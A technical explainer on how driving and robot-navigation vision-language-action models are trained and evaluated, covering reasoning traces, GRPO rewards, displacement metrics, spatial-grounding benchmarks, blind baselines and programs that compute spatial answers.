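# Verifying how driving and navigation models reason about space, cause and safety

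## Models that explain and act, and how they are tested

An embodied model is a machine-learning model whose outputs move a physical or simulated body, such as a car or a wheeled robot. Some of these models now write a short explanation before they move, such as "the light ahead is red, so stop." Researchers try to verify the explanation as well as the motion, because a car may stop correctly even though the explanation cites a light that governs another lane or a reason that had nothing to do with the braking. The same model may then drive through the next red light.

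Work on such models has grown quickly. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 130 methods that place an identifiable reasoning step between a driving model's observations and its actions. Written language is the most common form of that step.

### What goes in and what comes out

Most of these systems are built from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output actions as well. In driving, the action is usually a trajectory, which is a planned path for the next few seconds, given as a series of timed positions (waypoints). The vehicle the model controls is called the "ego vehicle", and the text the model writes before or alongside its action is called the reasoning trace.

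NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving VLA that several later projects build on. The model receives images from the car's cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It first generates a reasoning trace. A smaller network, the action expert, then takes the VLM's internal state, including the trace, and produces a series of accelerations and curvatures. A simple motion model converts these into 64 waypoints at ten per second, each with a position and a heading.

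The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) plans from three forward-facing views at four moments half a second apart, and outputs 50 waypoints over five seconds. The navigation instruction given to a model can be very coarse. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo collection of 4,021 rare and difficult driving segments, supplies one of three commands (go straight, go left, go right) and no hint about speed or lane changes.

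These models have to do all of this while the car is moving. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives Alpamayo 2 Edge's time from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels between two and three metres. Alpamayo 2 Edge has two billion parameters and writes a trace only when the situation calls for one.

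A robot navigating a building receives similar inputs to a driving model but has a different problem to solve. At each step the model receives an instruction, the current camera view and the history of earlier views and moves. In *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026), it then picks either a waypoint or a basic move such as forward, left, right or stop. Some tasks describe a route in words, while others only name an object to find, which may be three rooms away. *VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which trained models for both driving and navigation, describes the robot's task as deciding where to explore, how to approach the target and when to stop. Driving decisions, by contrast, often depend on a few things already in view, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping into the road.

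Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, argued that a robot should get no credit for passing close to its goal, since it might have got there by chance without recognising the place. They recommended that the robot end each episode with a dedicated action, and that evaluators judge its position at that moment. Researchers now usually count a run as a success if the robot stops within three metres of the goal. They also report "oracle success", which counts every run that came that close at any time. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign that the agent has difficulty learning when to stop. Recent agents still have this difficulty. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) lists five cases in which the agent stopped in the wrong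 place with at least 380 permitted moves left.

### Three steps of training

Training usually begins with imitation, in which the model learns from recorded scenes to output the path the human driver took. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries for this and for testing. Imitation teaches driving skill directly, but *GRAVA* (2026) notes that it is weak under distribution shift. Once the model drifts into a position the human drivers were never in, it has no example to follow.

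The next method is supervised training on written reasons. People, or a larger model, write a short explanation for each clip, and the driving model learns to reproduce the explanation along with the path. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments for this in a format it calls Chain of Causation, where each explanation gives one explicit driving decision and only the observed factors that led to it. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which is to minimise the sum of the action error and the text error. That sum does not measure whether the text and the action agree, so a model can improve on both and still write "yield" above a trajectory that accelerates. *Alpamayo-R1* identifies this inconsistency as a limit of supervised training, along with the invention of causes that are not in the scene.

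The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifier is any procedure that scores an output as right or wrong, or better or worse. NVIDIA combined three scores: a large reasoning model's grade for the trace, a yes-or-no check that the path matches the trace, and a rating of the path based on collisions, jerkiness and distance from the human's path. Zhou and colleagues used a single score from a judge, which is a verifier that is itself a trained model.

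The order of training can vary. The Qwen Team trained its VLM on driving questions and written reasons, then trained the part that generates paths, and finally applied reinforcement learning to that part alone. The team said it used reinforcement learning because a recorded path is only one of several acceptable futures, so pure imitation may penalise safe driving.

All three teams used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant of it. For one scene, the model produces a group of different outputs, eight in the Qwen Team's case and 16 in that of Zhou and colleagues. The verifier gives each output $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the group's average:

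$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation within the group. (NVIDIA's version leaves out the division.) Suppose that four outputs score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so the best output gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4 and the middle two get zero. Training then makes the best output more likely and the worst less likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model's starting behaviour.

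The method needs a verifier that can distinguish a better output from a worse one, but it doesn't need a reference answer. If the verifier ranks the worse output higher, training reinforces that output. Zhou and colleagues saw something like this when they paired an early version of their judge with randomly chosen training scenes. The model's reasoning score on a separate, fixed evaluation fell from 60.6 to 58.7, and its paths moved further from the human paths.

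### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses recorded data, so the model's actions do not change the images it receives next. If the model steers 30 centimetres too far left, the next image still comes from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on the road, each action changes the next observation. The same steering error would leave the car 30 centimetres off when the model makes its next decision, and small errors can add up until the car leaves the lane.

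Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, so most published figures come from them. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that good open-loop results do not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving, so NVIDIA also ran its model in 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. In robot navigation, researchers commonly test whole runs in simulated buildings, where every move changes the view. But they may use recordings to test reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, for example, scored their navigation model on 220 separate decisions from stored runs.

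### Distance from the human path

The standard open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the predicted trajectory and a reference, normally the path that the human drove:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

Here $T$ is the number of waypoints, and $\hat{p}_t$ and $p_t$ are the predicted and reference positions at time $t$.

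Now suppose a large box stands in the middle of a wide, empty one-way street, 30 metres ahead. The human driver passes it on the left. One model passes it on the right with the same clearance, and another drives straight on. All three travel at the same speed, so only their sideways positions differ. The table gives these positions in metres, with left as positive.

| Distance ahead | Human driver | Model passing on the right | Model driving straight on |
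|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 30 m (the box) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 40 m | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ADE** | | **2.4 m** | **1.2 m** |

The model on the right is 0, 4, 4, 4 and 0 metres from the human path at the five waypoints, an average error of 2.4 metres. The model that hits the box has half that error, so it scores better.

A common remedy is minADE₆, which scores only the closest of six trajectories the model produces. One of the six will probably pass on the left, so the measure no longer penalizes the model for also producing one that passes on the right. But the car can follow only one trajectory, and the five that don't count may all run into the box.

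The problem also occurs with real planners. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined three planners in 151 difficult scenes and asked whether each departure from the expert's path introduced a new threat. The planner with the lowest ADE (2.44 metres) added a threat in 65% of scenes, while the one with the highest (2.62 metres) did so in 51%. ADE therefore cannot be trusted to rank strong planners by safety, although a gap of only 18 centimetres does not make a low ADE a bad sign. Within a single planner's outputs, larger deviations did tend to go with more hazards.

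Xu and colleagues had expert raters score three candidate trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, to avoid relying on a single reference. A new trajectory gets credit for resembling the ones the raters scored highly. Three candidates still cover little of what a car might reasonably do. Sun and colleagues also found added threats in 40% of even the top-scoring group.

Navigation has a milder version of the same problem. The usual efficiency measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest possible path to the path the robot took. A robot that finds a refrigerator after 25 metres, when the direct route was 10, scores 0.4. *StopWatch* (2026) objects that only someone who already knew where the refrigerator was could have known to take the direct route. It instead uses as its reference the distance an expert explorer covers in the same search.

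### What a driving explanation claims

GRPO came out of work on mathematics, where verification can be easy because a problem has one answer, which a program can compare with a key. Driving explanations have no such key, and several explanations of the same action can be good. An explanation that closely resembles a good one may still be wrong, since swapping "left" for "right" changes only one word but may change the outcome. Conversely, Tang and colleagues note that a trash bin and a stalled car are far apart in language, but a driver has to avoid both.

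For example, a car approaches a junction on a green light, and its route goes straight on. A pedestrian stands by the crosswalk, and a vehicle is parked on the right shoulder. The car slows slightly and continues through the junction. A good explanation might be this sentence, which contains at least eight claims: "The light is green, so continue; a pedestrian is standing by the crosswalk and could step out, so slow slightly; the vehicle on the right is parked clear of the lane, so hold course."

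| Claim | What a check would need |
|---|---|
| The light is green for this lane | An image that shows the colour, and a map or label that links the light to the lane |
| A pedestrian is by the crosswalk | The positions of both, measured in the same coordinates |
| The pedestrian is standing still | Positions over several frames |
| The vehicle on the right is parked, clear of the lane | Its distance from the lane edge, its speed over time, and signs that it is not just waiting in traffic |
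| The pedestrian could step out | A forecast, since a recording shows only one outcome |
| The pedestrian is the reason for slowing | A second run of the model on the same scene without the pedestrian |
| Slowing slightly is enough | Speed, braking distance, the traffic rules, and a closed-loop test in which the pedestrian does step out |
| The car does slow and hold course | The speed and heading along the planned trajectory |

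Some of these checks are close to routine. NVIDIA's consistency reward handles the last row by translating the trajectory into simple manoeuvres and using rules to compare them with the trace. Part of the safety question can also be settled by calculation. *DriveReferee* (2026) computes from geometry alone whether a path hits something or leaves the drivable area, although an error in the map can still produce a wrong verdict. Checks involving traffic lights and lane directions require more information about the scene.

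Other rows, such as "parked", are harder to check than they look. In an example from the Qwen Team, two models counted vehicles as parked when they had only stopped in traffic. The claim that the pedestrian could step out is even harder to check, because it may be sound even though the pedestrian in the recording never moved.

An explanation can also fail by leaving something out. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) includes a judge that asks narrow questions, including whether every cited object is clearly visible, whether the trace contains anything invented, and whether it names at least one concrete cue. A trace that mentioned the green light but not the pedestrian would pass all three checks. Zhou and colleagues therefore score completeness separately in driving, so the judge must itself determine what mattered in the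 scene.

For a robot, the comparable explanation might be that the kitchen is probably through the door on the left, so turn left. The robot can see the door but not the kitchen. A floor plan would show whether the guess was correct, but even a wrong guess can be sensible given what the robot had seen so far. For navigation, Zhou and colleagues replace the completeness question with whether the move makes purposeful progress towards the goal. Before the target comes into view, that can mean exploring in a promising direction. They give an unsafe move a score of zero, however good the reasons for it.

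## Spatial grounding: tying words to places in the scene

Most of the claims in the junction explanation depend on where things are. Spatial grounding means correctly linking the words in a question or reasoning trace to the positions, distances and relations in the current scene. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) uses a version suited to robots, in which a spatial description has to lead to the right target, the right final arrangement or a decision not to act.

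The definition refers to the present scene because a model can give a correct answer by relying on what is typical. If pedestrians usually stand on the right-hand pavement, a model that always places them there will often be correct without locating them.

Grounding also differs from the simpler abilities of recognising an object, pointing to it in the image and estimating its distance. A model could report a pedestrian, draw a box around the right pixels, correctly give the distance as 13 metres, and still put the person on the wrong side of the car. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these abilities separately on driving videos from 63 countries and regions. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92 out of 100 for naming the type of road user, 58 for its distance from the car and 26 for its direction. *BEAR*, a set of 4,469 test items for embodied models, also has separate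 tasks for pointing and for spatial reasoning.

### From a pixel to a place

Suppose the car at the junction has one camera facing straight ahead and another turned 55° to the left. Each covers 35° to either side of its centre. The pedestrian stands 12 metres ahead of the car and 6 metres to its left, so both cameras capture them. The model's trace contains the phrase "the pedestrian on my left." To ground and use that phrase, the model has to get several layers right.

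| Layer | What the model must work out | Correct answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Image position | Where the pedestrian appears in each image | Towards the left edge of the front image, towards the right edge of the front-left image |
| Depth | How far away the pedestrian is | 13.4 m |
| The car's own frame of reference | Where that is relative to the car | 12 m ahead and 6 m left, a direction of 27° left |
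| Another agent's viewpoint | Where the pedestrian is for someone else | On the right of an oncoming driver who has yet to pass |
| Agreement across cameras | Whether the two images show one person or two | One |
| Change over time | Whether the pedestrian is moving | Standing still |

The two images disagree about which side the pedestrian is on. A model that takes "left" to mean the left of the picture would find one pedestrian on each side of the car. The correct calculation adds the camera's own heading to the angle in the image:

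$$\theta_{\text{car}} = \theta_{\text{camera}} + \phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the pedestrian's angle from the centre of the image, with left as positive. The cameras are close enough together to ignore the gap between them. The front camera gives 0° + 27° = 27°, and the front-left camera gives 55° − 28° = 27°. The directions match, and if the depths match too, the images show the same person.

After the car drives five metres straight ahead, the pedestrian, who has not moved, is 7 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left, at 41° and outside the front camera's view. In the front-left image, the pedestrian has shifted from 28° to 14° right of centre, which looks like someone walking left, away from the road. The model can determine that the pedestrian is standing still and could still step out only if it accounts for the car's five metres of movement.

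Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found errors of this kind in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked which way a road user was moving, the model sometimes based its answer on the road user's position in the frame but explained it by the road user's orientation.

Indoor robots have to make the same conversions, and they turn more sharply. When a robot turns to look behind it, a door that was on its left is now on its right. Tien-Smith and colleagues therefore define every direction in their tests from the robot's perspective, not from any one camera's. Without such a convention, nobody can judge whether an answer that uses "left" is correct.

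### Driving benchmarks with one image

*SURDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests the lower layers. It has 41,080 training questions and 9,250 test questions, based on images from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore with six cameras per car. Three of the six tasks concern a single object: which way it faces, where it is in the image and which range of distances it falls in. The others compare two objects. The researchers dropped mostly hidden objects and images with several objects of the same class, so that each question had one clear answer. They also asked for ranges instead of exact numbers, because a model could otherwise do passably well by always guessing the average.

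| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Small model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the object faces | 5.7 | 13.1 | 9.3 | 21.0 |
| Position in the image | 1.1 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 44.8 |
| Range of distance | 34.3 | 2.5 | 33.0 | 69.8 |
| Which object is closer | 8.8 | 11.6 | 69.3 | 49.3 |
| Left or right | 11.6 | 47.9 | 77.3 | 51.4 |
| In front or behind | 11.9 | 3.1 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
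| **Average** | **12.2** | **13.3** | **35.7** | **40.8** |

GPT-4o scores close to random guessing on average, but far below it on distance. This suggests that the model refused to answer, answered in the wrong format or consistently misread the question.

The task about front and behind shows how a model could consistently misread a question. The question defines the object farther from the camera as the one in front, but in everyday speech the car "in front" in a photograph is often the nearer one. A model that follows everyday usage can locate both cars correctly and still get nearly every answer backwards.

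The small model has three billion parameters. Its high average comes from the single-object tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beats it on all three comparisons. Guo and colleagues trained the small model first on written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, which included a reward for locating the object correctly. The second step raised the average from 26.9 to 40.8, but the average masks a drop in the score for front and behind from 21.6 to 8.5, which is below random guessing.

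Wang and colleagues tested a later generation of general models and found a similar advantage for small specialized models. Across all the spatial measures, GPT-5 scored 47, while a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on their data scored 74. For the direction of objects from the car, the scores were 26 and 74. However, the reference positions came from an automatic pipeline that used one model to detect objects and another to estimate the geometry. The fine-tuned model was trained on data from the same pipeline, so part of its lead may come from learning the pipeline's biases.

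### Combining several cameras

A car needs to combine views into a single picture of its surroundings, but the tests above use one view at a time. NuScenes-SpatialQA is much larger, with 3.5 million automatically generated question-answer pairs in 14 tasks, but it does not require a model to combine views either, as *DriveSpatial* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Vo and colleagues' own benchmark has 15,670 questions in 20 tasks, drawn from five collections of driving data. For each scene, they built a graph that records where every object is, what it is doing and which cameras see it, then used rules to turn the graph into questions. Questions that test whether a model recognises the same object in different images use only objects seen by at least two cameras. If a question asks how two objects are placed relative to each other, no camera may see both. People spent about 160 hours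 checking the questions and passed 77% of them unchanged. The researchers revised or discarded the rest.

On a subset of 1,000 questions, people scored 83.4 and GPT-5, the strongest of 15 models, scored 55.0. The scoring formula is odd because it subtracts an error in distances and counts from a percentage, but averaging the accuracies alone gives a similar gap, with 87% for people and 58% for GPT-5.

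GPT-5 did well on questions close to plain geometry. It matched people at judging whether an object would fit in a space (96% against 95%) and made slightly smaller errors than they did in numerical estimates. It did far worse than people at putting the camera views in order (50% against 95%) and at imagining the scene from another position (45% against 85%). A model with these scores could estimate the distance to a pedestrian well and still lose track of which camera view the pedestrian was in.

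Vo and colleagues argue that models are limited mainly by how well they build the scene, since those that do this better also do better on other tasks. That correlation is weak evidence, because a stronger model tends to be better at everything. In a more direct test, the models received an overhead map of the scene, drawn from the correct positions. With the map, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 47.7% to 54.5% on questions about time and from 50.6% to 52.2% on questions about relations between objects. The lack of a map therefore explains some of the failures, but even with the map the model got nearly half of these questions wrong.

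In Vo and colleagues' tests, asking three models to reason step by step lowered their average scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports larger drops on a simpler task, counting visible floors. A Qwen3.5 model with two billion parameters answered 59% of the questions correctly when it replied at once and 43% when it reasoned first. With four billion parameters, the figures were 74% and 66%. Alpamayo 2 Edge is about as small, though it has had training in driving that these models lack. When a small model has misjudged where something is, further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

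### Maps, turns and a fire

For navigation, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested reasoning about a space separately from seeing it. Some of their tasks present a map as text, with symbols for walls, free cells, the start and the goal. GPT-5 drew a valid route in all 100 trials on each of three such maps. Another task gave the model five images from a short walk and asked whether the walker turned left or right. GPT-5 was correct 64% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 73%), where chance is 50%. Most of the other models scored between 40% and 60%, and many tended to answer "right" whichever way the walker had turned. GPT-5 could evidently plan a route on a map it was given, but it struggled to work out a basic spatial fact from images.

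In one of the map tasks, some cells had unknown status, and the only route to the goal passed through at least one of them. The model could assume unknown cells were passable and draw a route, or assume they were blocked and report that no route existed. GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of trials. Some of its failures were diagonal moves, which the instructions forbade and which could make a robot hit the corner of a wall.

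The study's best-known result comes from a text-only test. The prompt describes what lies in front, behind, to the left and to the right of someone in a burning building, and the model has to choose a direction. In the harder version, the person also mentions important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 trials. In 32 it sent the person towards the documents, and in one to a server room that the description never mentioned. All 100 trials used the same prompt, so the 32% failure rate can't be generalized to other fires.

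An average success rate would have hidden this. Across the ten text tasks that Han and colleagues report, Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 84% and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 51%, because the older model failed almost every map beyond the easiest. Anyone choosing a model for an evacuation robot by its average would pick the newer one, even though the older one chose the exit every time. Evaluations therefore have to report success rates by task and sort failures by how they would affect a person.

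### Separating a spatial error from a clumsy one

A robot that fails to put a green pen to the left of a red block may have misunderstood "left", mistaken one object for another or dropped the pen. A success rate doesn't show which of these happened. Tien-Smith and colleagues designed tests to tell them apart, using a real robot arm and VLAs trained on 1,200 demonstrations.

The main control changes only the instruction, keeping the scene and the required motion the same. In one scene, the robot must put the crushed drink can closest to a toy aeroplane into a bowl. The control instruction names the can directly, so the same movement requires no spatial inference. If the model succeeds with the direct instruction but picks the wrong can with the spatial one, the grip and the movement are unlikely to be the problem.

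Three models completed all the tests. On 120 matched scenes, they succeeded 61%, 45% and 42% of the time with spatial instructions, and 89%, 83% and 82% of the time with direct ones. The gap remained when the researchers reworded both kinds of instruction. Tien-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds differ in more than the spatial inference required. The control therefore makes a spatial failure likely but doesn't prove it in each case.

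The tests also used only objects from the training, to rule out unfamiliar objects as a cause of failure. For example, the training data used the phrase "upside-down" for a striped cup but never for a white one, although the models did learn to move a white cup under a direct instruction. In the test, the robot had to choose an upside-down white cup over an upright one. Across all tasks, success was 68% to 73% on pairings from the training and 41% to 52% on new pairings of familiar parts. The models had apparently tied some spatial words to particular objects.

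All three models failed all 50 new counting tasks, and the arm failed to act in 148 of the 150 runs. When the bowl already held the right number of objects, so that the correct response was to do nothing, the same models succeeded in 80% to 85% of runs, probably because they tend to stay still. A car that brakes for every pedestrian would likewise pass a test made up only of pedestrians who step out. Safety tests therefore need to pair each scene in which waiting is correct with a similar scene in which it is wrong.

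These are tabletop tasks with at most five objects to choose from, so the success rates do not apply to vehicles or to robots that move through buildings, but the method could. For example, in a corridor, "enter the second door on the left" and "enter the door with the red sign" can refer to the same door and require the same path.

### Right answers without looking

A model can answer many questions about a driving scene from language patterns alone, because roads are predictable and questions often hint at their answers. This is the main threat to the validity of spatial benchmarks, since the score doesn't reveal whether the model used the image. The standard check is a blind baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions without the images.

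Xie and colleagues ran this check on 12 VLMs with DriveBench, their benchmark of 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. The models answered with clean images, with no images, and with images corrupted in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness, an obstructed lens or lost frames. Without images, they scored about as well as with clean ones and wrote plausible explanations of scenes they had never received. They could sometimes tell that an image was damaged, but mentioned it only when asked. In a car, such a model could write a confident trace about a clear road while mud covers the camera.

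These scores were partly a result of the data. In the earlier collection that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement, so a program could reach that score by giving the same answer every time. Automatic scoring of free text added to the problem by giving high marks to fluent and plausible answers.

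When a model scores the same with and without images, the questions cannot show whether it used the images or ignored them. Most fixes therefore start by changing the questions.

Xie and colleagues resampled their benchmark to balance the answers more evenly, which makes habitual answers easier to detect. On an even mix of left and right turns, a model that always answers "right" scores only 50%. They also removed questions that needed several frames and preferred images that GPT-4o could interpret, taking this as a sign that a single frame held enough information. These choices tilt the benchmark towards images GPT-4o could already interpret and leave out much of the change over time that a driver has to follow.

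Another fix is to choose images in which the usual answer is wrong. Under the rules in *Seeing is Believing* (2026), writers find something abnormal in an image and ask about it without hinting that it is unusual. All three wrong options must be answers that common sense would suggest. For driving, the image might show a car parked against the direction of traffic, with a question about which way it faces. A model that relies on how cars usually park will choose a wrong option.

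Vo and colleagues used their rules about cameras for the same purpose, and then tested whether the rules had worked. Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on relations between objects rose from 36% with no images to 51% with all of them, and its overall score rose as the researchers added cameras. On questions about building the scene, its accuracy rose only from 33% to 43%, and always picking the most frequent answer would give 33%. Two models specialised for driving, RoboTron-Drive and Ego3D, averaged 28% and 32% with every camera available, no better than always picking the most frequent answer.

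*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a successor called USB, which extends the tests with damaged images. USB applies 20 kinds of disturbance to unstructured driving situations and scores both the decision and the reasoning. Other work tries to improve the model itself. One method, AGLA, hides the parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the question and combines the model's predictions from the full and masked versions.

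A good benchmark needs a low blind score, but that score doesn't show whether a correct answer came from the right part of the image. For example, the model might have inferred a pedestrian's position from the crosswalk. Moving the pedestrian while leaving the crosswalk in place would test this, provided that the move changes the correct answer.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Models newer than GPT-5 are much better at some of these tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about which objects are closer, which lie to the left and which are within a given distance. In some of these questions, a movement has changed the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 94% of the questions about relations and 86% of those about distance thresholds correctly. People scored 87% and 71%, though on a different subset of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also did better than people on both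 kinds. People made most of their mistakes by failing to update the scene. When a movement changed which object was closer, they were right 54% of the time, and every wrong answer had been correct before the movement.

Other tests show large weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best model got 27.5% of the counting questions right, and no model exceeded 50% on visual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed a Qwen model on colour. *FlowBench* also includes counting, so the difference in scores between the two benchmarks probably comes more from the images and the choice of questions than from counting itself. A good score on one spatial benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict a good score on another.

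*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives causes for 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive visual tasks. Visual perception errors made up 53% and abstract reasoning errors only 5%. Most of the rest involved things the model had to infer but could not see. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. Other causes closely match the layers of spatial grounding: mistaking the direction an object faces, reasoning from the wrong viewpoint, and treating two things that overlap in the picture as if they touched in space. In driving, a missed cue is especially hard to catch from the reasoning trace because every statement in the trace may be true.

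Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models succeed on easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped them into families of four close variants, and ran each prompt repeatedly. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The stricter figure is more relevant to a car, which has to interpret nearly the same scene many times as it approaches a junction.

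Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that had defeated at least one earlier model, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail on simple tasks in general. Its error breakdown is still informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

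## Checking spatial answers by computation

A short program can compute which side of the car a pedestrian is on from the positions of both, then compare the model's answer with the result. Such programs are the most reliable verifiers for spatial questions because they return the same verdict every time and anyone can inspect their rules. The positions come from a simulator, which stores them exactly, or from people who label objects in recordings made with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

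### One question, step by step

Before a program can answer "How far away is the pedestrian, and on which side?", someone must define the terms. *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (2026) presents a benchmark based on nuScenes in which every computed question specifies the objects, the moments in the recording, the coordinate frame and a rule that turns positions into an answer. Distance is measured along the ground from a fixed point on the car to the centre of the object. The coordinate frame has one axis pointing forward and another pointing left.

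The table below uses invented coordinates, chosen to match the pedestrian at the junction, 12 metres ahead of the car and 6 metres to its left. Map positions are in metres east and north. The car's heading $\psi$ is 36.9° north of east, so $\cos\psi = 0.8$ and $\sin\psi = 0.6$. If the pedestrian is $\Delta_E$ metres east and $\Delta_N$ metres north of the car, the position in the car's own frame is:

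$$x_{\text{ahead}} = \Delta_E\cos\psi + \Delta_N\sin\psi, \qquad y_{\text{left}} = -\Delta_E\sin\psi + \Delta_N\cos\psi$$

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the map positions | Car (200, 100), pedestrian (206, 112) | |
| Subtract | 206 − 200 and 112 − 100 | 6 m east, 12 m north |
| Change to the car's frame | 6 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.6 and −6 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.8 | 12 m ahead, 6 m left |
| Distance | √(12² + 6²) | 13.4 m |
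| Bearing | arctan(6 / 12) | 27° left |
| Tolerance | 1 m + 5% of 13.4 m | 11.7 to 15.1 m |
| Score the answer "14 metres, on the left" | Within tolerance, correct side | 1 |

Without the change of frame, the pedestrian would appear 6 metres ahead and 12 metres to the left. The distance would still be 13.4 metres, but the bearing would be 63°. A benchmark with only distance questions can't detect this mistake. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (2025) has separate questions for the offset along the car's direction of travel and the offset to the side. *GeoVLDrive* (2026) requires both coordinates at once and gives the axes and units in the prompt.

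Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on the chosen tolerance. The table uses the rule from *nuReasoning* (2026), which allows an error of 5% plus one metre. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) allows only 5%, so it would accept answers between 12.7 and 14.1 metres and reject 15 metres, which the *nuReasoning* rule accepts. For a pedestrian two metres away, the *nuReasoning* rule accepts anything from 0.9 to 3.1 metres, and a driver's decision could easily change within that range.

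A question can be unfair even if its computed answer is correct. If a van hides a pedestrian from every camera, the program has the pedestrian's position but the model can't find it from the images. The lidar benchmark leaves out objects that returned no laser reflections. *Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter check to questions about generated 3D scenes. Its program rejects a question if the images don't show enough to answer it or if more than one option would be correct. People who had only the images judged 196 of 200 accepted questions answerable, and agreed with the program's answer on 195 of those.

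Li and colleagues also measured how much exact answers matter in training. Training on computed answers raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 50.5. When they instead used answers produced by a model, which matched the computed ones 86.7% of the time, the average after training was 47.6, slightly below the score before training.

### Partial credit for near misses

A right-or-wrong score works well for grading a finished model, but it is of little use for training a model to estimate distances. Suppose a model in training gives four answers, which miss the pedestrian's true distance by 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 metres. Under the 5% rule, all four score zero. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so every advantage is also zero and the model learns nothing from the answers, even though the largest error was three times the smallest.

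Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, replace this score with one that falls gradually as the error grows:

$$r = \frac{2}{1+\exp(k\,e)}, \qquad e = (\hat{y}-y)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the true value and $k$ sets the strictness. A perfect answer gets a reward of 1. Training begins with $k$ close to 1 and ends with it close to 100, so the reward is lenient at first and almost binary by the end.

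| Error | Right or wrong (5% rule) | Smooth reward, $k = 1$ | Smooth reward, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 | 0.995 | 0.54 |
| 1 m | 0 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2 m | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 3 m | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00 |

The four wrong answers now get different rewards, at least early in training. But even the lenient version gives almost no reward for a three-metre error. That may suit the scanned rooms that supplied much of the training data, where distances are short. For a pedestrian 50 metres down the road, an estimate that is off by three metres is good, so a driving version would need to measure the error relative to the distance.

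Another problem is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the best of four terrible answers can get as large an advantage as the best of four good ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore multiply each advantage by the answer's own reward. In the example, the answer one metre off keeps about half of its advantage (0.88 instead of 1.63). The penalty for the answer three metres off shrinks from 0.90 to almost nothing, so the method reinforces good answers but barely discourages the worst ones.

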